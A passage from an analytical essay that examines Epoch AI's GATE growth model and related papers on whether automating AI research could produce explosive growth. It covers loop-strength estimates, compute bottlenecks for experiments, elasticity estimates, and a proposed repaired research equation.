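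The economists Trammell and Korinek, who have reviewed the research on growth under full automation, similarly conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

In such a boom, the growth rate of software efficiency depends on how fast the economy grows. If output grew by 30 percent a year and research kept a constant share of it, growth in software efficiency would settle at about 12 percent a year, using the paper's value of φ. For software efficiency to keep growing at its starting rate of 70 percent a year, output would have to more than triple every year, even ignoring the ceiling.

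### Putting AI in the laboratory

In GATE, every software gain must first affect the world economy before it can help research. A software gain could instead put more AI researchers to work the same day. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) models this direct effect. It defines AI labour as software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip, and lets AI labour replace human labour in research as well as in production.

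Davidson and colleagues start from an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that a machine that could outdo humans at every intellectual activity could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." He left out diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues compare this with farming, where tractors produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people could build better tractors. That loop did not explode, perhaps partly because each improvement was harder to find than the last.

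They derive a condition for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. With their estimates rounded, it is:

0.5 fₐ + fᵧ + fₛ + 5 fₕ > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated in one part of the economy: fᵧ in producing goods and services, fₛ in software research, fₕ in hardware research and fₐ in all other research. The weights on software and hardware research are their returns, λ/φ. The hardware weight is 5, based on the history of Moore's law. The software weight is rounded to 1, based on estimates of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software.

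If AI takes over all software research and nothing else, the left-hand side is therefore 0.825 or 1.3, so the loop meets the condition with one estimate but not the other. Both estimates come from the same 2024 study that Epoch used for GATE, so most of the gap between them and GATE's 0.44 comes from Epoch's decision to discount λ for money while leaving φ unchanged. The rest of the difference between the models is how research responds to software. Doubling software immediately doubles research labour in the model with AI researchers, while in GATE it raises the research budget by 57 percent, or by 100 percent after capital has had time to adjust.

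The large weight on hardware research matters more than the dispute over software. With the lower estimate of 0.825, automating all software research and 4 percent of hardware research is enough to make growth explosive. Without any software automation, automating a little over 20 percent of hardware research would be enough. Full automation of production gives exactly 1, the threshold for explosive growth, so automating any research as well exceeds it. This agrees with the account of GATE's boom above.

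*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a later paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), tests the idea in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The 2025 weights help explain why 5 percent can be enough. With those weights, 5 percent automation adds about 0.33 to the left-hand side, and 0.25 of that comes from hardware research. Without hardware research's contribution, the total under the Stockfish estimate would be 0.90, below the threshold.

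Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has put rough odds on whether each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress. It gives software research by itself about a 50 percent chance, better chip technology about 65 percent, and the production of more chips about 80 percent. These odds are not independent of the 2025 slides and the 2026 paper, because Forethought based them on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who wrote both. They do show that the people who modelled automated research most directly still give software alone only about an even chance.

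The 2025 condition may be easier to satisfy than it would be in reality, because it leaves out ceilings, adjustment costs and construction delays. It also assumes that any input can substitute for any other, so a shortage of data or of chips for experiments can never stop progress. Davidson and colleagues list all of these limitations except the missing ceilings. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

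### How strong the loop is now

Both models describe what happens after AI has taken over large parts of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it stands. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. This is the frozen-hardware test again, without the detour through the economy. Three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

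return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to software

The return to research equals λ/φ. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, since both the staff of the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have grown at about that rate. The ratio is therefore about 1.

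Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. They assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency is worth the same 15 points, so one point takes about 15 percent more efficiency. The loop in which better AI speeds up AI research sustains itself if one more point makes that research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

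They found almost no direct evidence on whether it does, so they made a rough estimate from the past two years. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, well below the 15 percent needed.

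The fourfold figure comes from what employees reported about themselves in a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The next table applies the formula to several gains. The threshold is a strength of 1. The last column replaces the threefold yearly gain in software with the tenfold gain that Anson Ho considers most likely.

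| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength, software tripling yearly | Loop strength, software growing tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12 times | about 15% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

(The loop strengths are hand calculations from the formula in the paper, with research effort tripling each year throughout.)

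Whether the loop is too weak today therefore depends on which estimate of software progress is right. With Ho's figure and the employees' own estimate of their productivity, the loop is already just past the threshold. But both of these inputs are high estimates, and the true strength is probably well below what they imply. Staff are also only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 percent, and with software tripling each year, the loop strength drops from 0.56 to 0.19.

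GATE's loop strength for the present is much lower. Under the same assumptions as before, a 1 percent gain in software raises output by about 0.12 percent at the point where AI begins to take over new tasks. Multiplying this by λ/φ gives 0.05. Even the cautious estimate of 0.19 is nearly four times that. AI already helps the people who write AI software far more than it has enlarged the world economy, and GATE does not model that help.

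Cunningham and colleagues also describe an acceleration that GATE rules out. AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as writing code that a computer can check, without becoming much better at most other work. Software efficiency could then rise rapidly with little effect on economic output.

### Reasons for doubt in both directions

An acceleration may be real but end quickly. Suppose a training run has two stages that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, the whole run would still use half as much as before, and further progress would depend on improving the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A method can also reach its own limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. GATE's single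 ceiling on software captures this second limit on average, but the model doesn't show the first because it combines all efficiency gains into one number.

Frozen hardware could be a bigger obstacle than either model allows. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past decade's algorithmic gains helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that holds for future ideas, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent algorithms but lack the compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that the pattern arose because researchers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If their stock of chips stopped growing, they might find methods suited to what they had. Past data can't separate the two explanations because compute grew throughout the period.

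However, the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic reports that when its researchers compared human and AI decisions about what to try next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also expect research to keep becoming more responsive to capability, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figure for the latest few points could be much higher than the two-year average of 9 percent a point.

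In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Better data from AI labs would narrow the range. The paper lists the data needed: how quickly algorithms improve inside each company, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how many technical advances come from AI. Data on the spending split is becoming urgent because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use is now a sizeable part of the research budget, total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year. In that case, the return to research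 has already fallen below the 1 that the calibration assumes, unless software progress has sped up to match.

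## Adding experiment compute and AI researchers to the model

OpenAI already uses part of its research compute to run AI models that write code for its researchers, and AI labs also need chips for experiments. GATE includes neither use. Ryan Greenblatt raised both gaps in *Comments from Ryan*, his review for Epoch AI, and they are the most serious objections to using the model for questions about automated research.

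### What Greenblatt objected to

GATE doesn't specify what share of compute goes to research experiments. Greenblatt believed that research takes more compute than training or useful inference does. If he was right, GATE omits the largest use of compute, and its planner divides compute only among smaller uses.

His other main objection concerned the speed and quality of AI researchers. AI systems trained with more compute should get better at research, and they may also work much faster than people, so a laboratory using them would make more progress on the same budget. Greenblatt couldn't tell how GATE handled this, but its assumptions seemed to him "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". He had a similar doubt about chip factories. Very capable AI might build them faster, or even bypass the present supply chain with something like nanotechnology.

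Greenblatt also ran the playground's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median expectation. That scenario sets many parameters to extreme values at once, so he and Epoch probably disagree about the model's structure as well as its numbers. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that changing the parameters couldn't make up for the modelling choices he disagreed with. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so each point needs checking against the equations.

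### Checking the objections

Greenblatt is right that the equations in *GATE* set aside no compute for experiments. The paper's long section on limitations covers many topics, including data, labour markets and competition between companies, but doesn't mention experiments.

He also asked how GATE handles falling returns as software approaches its limits. The model does account for them, through a ceiling on software efficiency.

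GATE accounts for speed by counting an AI that works ten times as fast as a person as ten digital workers. This is reasonable for work that many people can do in parallel, but less so for work where each step depends on the one before. Quality has an upper limit, because more training adds nothing once AI can do every task that people do. Neither speed nor quality directly affects software research, because digital workers don't appear in the software equation.

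AI also cannot change how quickly the world builds chip factories in the model. The exponent and timescale of the adjustment cost stay fixed for the whole run, even after AI can do all the engineering and construction work. A user could choose lower values, but they would apply from the first year.

### Why Epoch counts dollars

Erdil and colleagues use total spending as their measure to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. They suggest a lower λ for anyone who expects people to remain a bottleneck. They add that spending becomes a more relevant measure as AI takes over research, because research then relies less on people.

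There is something to this. A dollar can pay for a researcher or for an AI system that does the same work, and a model that counts dollars doesn't need to know which. But the method assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of research, and AI would change that. After a hundredfold gain in software efficiency, the same chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.4, Epoch's estimate for labour, this would make software progress 6.3 times as fast. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would divide the pace by 4.4, so progress would still end up somewhat faster than before. GATE includes only the division. (These are hand calculations from the paper's values. They ignore the ceiling and any shortage of chips for experiments.)

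Changing λ can't supply the missing effect, because λ acts on the budget, and in this example the budget stays the same.

Lowering λ doesn't represent a shortage very well either, because progress keeps getting faster as the budget grows, even though the gains are tiny relative to the spending. With λ at 0.0625, the bottom of Epoch's range, a budget 1,000 times as large makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and one a million times as large makes it 2.4 times as fast. But if chips for experiments are scarce, hiring more researchers eventually achieves almost nothing.

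Footnote 23 of the paper states that this release "does not allow for the AI automation of research" or of other activities that affect output mainly through general productivity. The footnote belongs to a sentence about holding general productivity constant. It excludes automating research that raises general productivity, such as research on drugs or batteries, but not all research, as its first half alone might suggest. Research on AI software raises effective compute instead, so it falls under the paper's defence of counting dollars, which allows for automation in principle but gives it no separate term.

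### Errors in opposite directions

Leaving out experiments makes GATE too optimistic. The direct effect, which is to free up chips for other uses, is fairly small. If experiments took half of all effective compute and the planner cut everything else in proportion, training runs would be half as large. With effective compute growing 3.4-fold a year, as in the earlier worked example, each stage of automation would then arrive about seven months later. If experiments took a quarter, the delay would be about three months.

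The effect on research itself could be much larger. In GATE, a planner can raise software spending from $5 billion to $1.1 trillion a year and get the full benefit without using any more chips for experiments.

Epoch includes a factor of 0.35 to account for higher salaries and weaker recruits. This factor stays in place for the whole run, so the model underestimates software progress once AI does the research. Without the factor, a tenfold increase in the budget would make software progress 2.5 times as fast instead of 1.4 times.

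AI researchers need chips, though, and GATE makes it expensive to buy chips quickly. In the worked example for hardware, doubling a year's spending from $200 billion to $400 billion buys only 26 percent more new computation. That is an exponent of 0.34, almost the same as Epoch's 0.35 for hiring people. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that Epoch's factor might remain about right for a year or so after AI took over research, if all the AI researchers needed new chips. After that the factor should rise, because the stock of chips keeps growing. A laboratory could also move chips from other work immediately.

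### A repaired equation

The smallest repair that covers both errors replaces research dollars with two inputs:

(dS/dt) / S = θ · S^(−φ) · F^λ · Λ

F = [ w · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

E is the compute used for experiments, and L is human and artificial research labour combined. Both start at 1, so an E of 2 means twice the initial amount. F is the total research input, which also starts at 1. S, φ and the ceiling term Λ keep their earlier meanings. Because everything else on the right-hand side starts at 1, θ is the starting growth rate, 0.7 by default. λ returns to 0.4 because the input is no longer money.

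The elasticity σ determines how easily labour and experiments can replace each other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the total. The weight w is the initial share of research costs spent on experiments, assuming laboratories divide their budgets in the most productive way.

The compute budget needs two new entries:

training + inference on automated tasks + experiments + AI researchers ≤ C

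Salaries for human researchers stay in the output budget. The cost of the chips shouldn't go there as well, because the planner has already paid for them under M.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a research equation of the same form. They derive what it takes for software progress to keep accelerating while the number of chips stays fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. In GATE's notation, and without a ceiling, the conditions are:

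- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than φ. Values of 0.4 and 0.32 pass.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's weight times λ must be larger than φ. With equal weights, 0.2 against 0.32 fails.
- If σ is below 1, φ must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative φ fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers set off an explosion without AI. So their answer depends almost entirely on whether σ is above or below 1.

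### How far unlimited researchers can go

Even when σ is below 1, AI researchers can still speed up progress for a while. To see how much, keep experiment compute at its starting level and let labour grow without limit. The labour term in F then shrinks to zero, which leaves:

maximum F = w^(−σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, research input can at most double if σ is 0.5 and rise 16-fold if σ is 0.8. Software progress scales with research input to the power of 0.4, so it becomes up to about 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 3 times as fast in the second. GATE's default growth of 70 percent a year would then become 92 or 212 percent, before fishing-out and the ceiling slow it down again.

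The table adds other values of σ. It also includes a weight of two-thirds for experiments, which fits the earlier estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing AI models, if the rest is spent on experiments.

| σ | Maximum research input, w = 1/2 | Software speed-up | Maximum research input, w = 2/3 | Software speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.07 times | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |
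| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.61 | 3 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 3 times | 5.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 12 times | 38 times | 4.3 times |

(All of these figures are hand calculations from the repaired equation with λ at 0.4.)

An elasticity just below 1 is therefore a weak bottleneck in practice. A laboratory that improved its software 12 times as fast would transform the field, even though its progress would still be mathematically bottlenecked.

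Getting near some of these limits also takes a great many researchers. The next table compares the repaired equation, with equal weights, to GATE's original. The multiplier applies to money in the GATE column and to labour in the others.

| Increase in the input | GATE, λ = 0.14 | Labour only, λ = 0.4 | Repaired, σ = 0.5 | Repaired, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
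| 1,000 times | 2.6 | 16 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 million times | 6.9 | 251 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

GATE's two errors partly cancel out. Its low exponent, which Epoch chose for reasons related to hiring, slows research about as much as a moderate shortage of experiments would. For increases of up to about a thousandfold, GATE's speed-up is close to the repaired equation's with a σ of 0.8. For larger increases, GATE's speed-up keeps climbing while the repaired equation's levels off.

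The limit rises as the supply of chips grows. With unlimited labour and a σ below 1, software efficiency eventually grows 1.25 times (λ/φ) as fast as experiment compute, as long as it is far from its ceiling. If laboratories doubled their experiment compute every year, software efficiency would eventually grow about 2.4-fold a year. Software would still improve faster than the hardware stock grew, but it could keep accelerating only if the supply of chips accelerated too.

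### Counting experiments

All of this assumes that E counts physical computation. GATE's compute budget is in effective FLOP, so anyone who copies a number from it into E has to divide by software efficiency first. Without this step, doubling software efficiency would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so research input would double whatever the value of σ, and chips would never become a bottleneck.

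There is a case for counting that way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. An experiment that requires a model of that quality now needs far fewer chips. But a test of how a method behaves in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP still needs 10²⁴ FLOP, however good the algorithms are.

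Whitfill and Wu use a stricter measure of research compute. They assume that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, so they divide research compute by training compute. If a laboratory spends as much compute on research as on training, it can run one experiment at full size. If results from runs a thousandth of that size carry over reliably, it can run 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise this ratio, because they increase effective compute for research and for training equally. Buying more chips doesn't raise it either if the laboratory's training runs grow just as fast.

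The right definition probably depends on the idea being tested. An hour on one machine may be enough to test a bug fix in training code. But small experiments would understate the value of innovations like those Gundlach and colleagues identified, which mainly help large runs. If future ideas are similar, the stricter count is more accurate.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

The repaired equation needs a starting amount of experiment compute, and public figures are scarce. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu rely on this ratio. It would make research a quarter of research and training compute combined, and a smaller share of all compute once the chips that serve customers are included.

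Greenblatt's impression was that research used more compute than either training or useful inference. If those are the only three uses, research must take more than a third of the total. So the two accounts can't both be right about the same laboratory in the same year unless they define the categories differently, which they may well do. For example, a company could count a large trial run that never becomes a product as training, while a researcher could count it as an experiment.

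A user of the repaired model could try both a quarter and a half as the share of compute used for experiments. The choice makes little difference to the rest of the economy, as the delays of three and seven months show, but it matters more for research. A laboratory that uses a quarter of its compute on experiments can double that amount by cutting other work by a third, while one that already uses half can't double it without more chips.

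Estimating the weight w requires different data, on the cost of experiments relative to the cost of researchers. Running AI researchers also takes compute, which the repaired equation counts as labour. This makes a single figure for "research compute" hard to use, since it would combine compute for experiments with compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat them separately in their own model.

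### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu made the only direct attempt to measure σ, the percentage change in compute per researcher for each 1 percent change in their relative price. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace researchers, a laboratory should respond by using much more compute per researcher, but if it can't, the ratio should barely change.

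Compute per researcher rose steeply, and the first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, far above 1. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis using near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages because training runs had grown so much, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

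| Data and method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version, but a different calculation of compute prices puts σ for raw compute at 0.89 (standard error 0.10), below the threshold of 1 that their theory depends on. The estimate from 2020 onwards isn't clearly above 1 either. In the repaired equation with equal weights, though, a σ of 0.89 still allows software progress to speed up about tenfold, so none of the first method's estimates imply a tight bottleneck.

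The near-frontier estimates have a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption fixes research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, even though the study is meant to measure how laboratories trade researchers against experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation, but this close fit does little to support the estimate because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

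Averaging the two estimates could be misleading, because they measure different things. Users who think small experiments are enough should try values of σ above 1, and those who think ideas need testing near full scale should try values between 0 and 0.5.

### Researchers who can do only part of the job

The repaired equation adds AI researchers to human ones, which implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace any scientist. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Greenblatt makes a similar point about quality.

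Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. AI can improve by becoming more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do, or more capable, so that it can do new tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because with efficiency alone the human tasks limit overall progress, and with capability alone the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

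For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli calculates a return that must be above 1. Efficiency has recently grown by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and the staff of leading laboratories by 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, which gives a return of 3.45. When he varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against treating this share as a probability.

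His calculation uses an elasticity between research tasks of 0.61, taken from GATE. Epoch derived that value from studies of how machines and workers replace each other in the whole economy, so it isn't evidence about AI laboratories. The value matters little here, because a hand calculation from his formula still gives a capability return of about 1.35 with an elasticity of 0.

The treatment of compute matters more. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out experiments, so his 49 percent applies to a world where experiments are never scarce. He also measures past research effort by staff alone. If experiment compute tripled each year, like the world's stock of AI chips, and counted for half of research effort, total effort would have grown by 0.98 a year instead of 0.86. The efficiency return would then be 0.94, just below the threshold. (This is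 a hand calculation that averages the two growth rates.)

### The case for broad automation

Two of GATE's core contributors, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued in 2025 that broad automation of ordinary work matters more than automated research. Erdil also discussed the question in *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about GATE. The model's design fits Erdil and Barnett's view, since AI helps research in GATE only by growing the wider economy.

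A low σ would strengthen their case. If AI researchers can make software progress only 1.3 or even 3 times as fast before they run short of compute for experiments, any further acceleration needs more chips, which an economy already enlarged by AI can pay for. Cunningham and colleagues include the same link in the fuller version of their model, where higher output pays for compute and data, which eases the bottlenecks on research.

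Broad automation also seems to be worth more money than automating research alone. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, while GATE's starting budgets for hardware and software research total $105 billion. Even if AI did all of that research for free, the saving would be about 0.2 percent of the world's wages.

But this compares only the cost of research, and its benefits can be far greater. In GATE's first year, $5 billion of software research raises effective compute by 70 percent. Under the adjustment cost equation, buying enough chips for the same increase would cost about $40 billion before depreciation with the smallest starting stock considered earlier, and $1.2 trillion with the largest. This overstates the advantage of research, since the $5 billion doesn't pay for any experiments. Still, with the largest stock, experiments would have to be very expensive to cancel that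 advantage.

GATE can't settle the argument, because it leaves out most of the ways automated research could matter. Broad automation drives growth in every run because the model contains no other strong source of growth.

The two sides also disagree about timing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt later debated whether human-level AI could build runaway superintelligence by 2032. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, described a scenario in which it does so within about a year of arriving. Broad automation would then come too late to pay for the chips, since a new chip factory alone takes about two years to build. Patel has been sceptical because he expects shortages of compute and of data from human experts.

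GATE doesn't include expert data, and neither does the repaired equation, where it would be a third input. Researchers disagree about how scarce it will be. Cunningham and colleagues cite predictions that a shortage of good data will hold back AI, and a 2024 study that found that most algorithmic progress lets models make better use of the data they have.

Laboratories could measure the elasticity between researchers and experiments directly by giving similar research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what the teams achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan to run trials of this kind.
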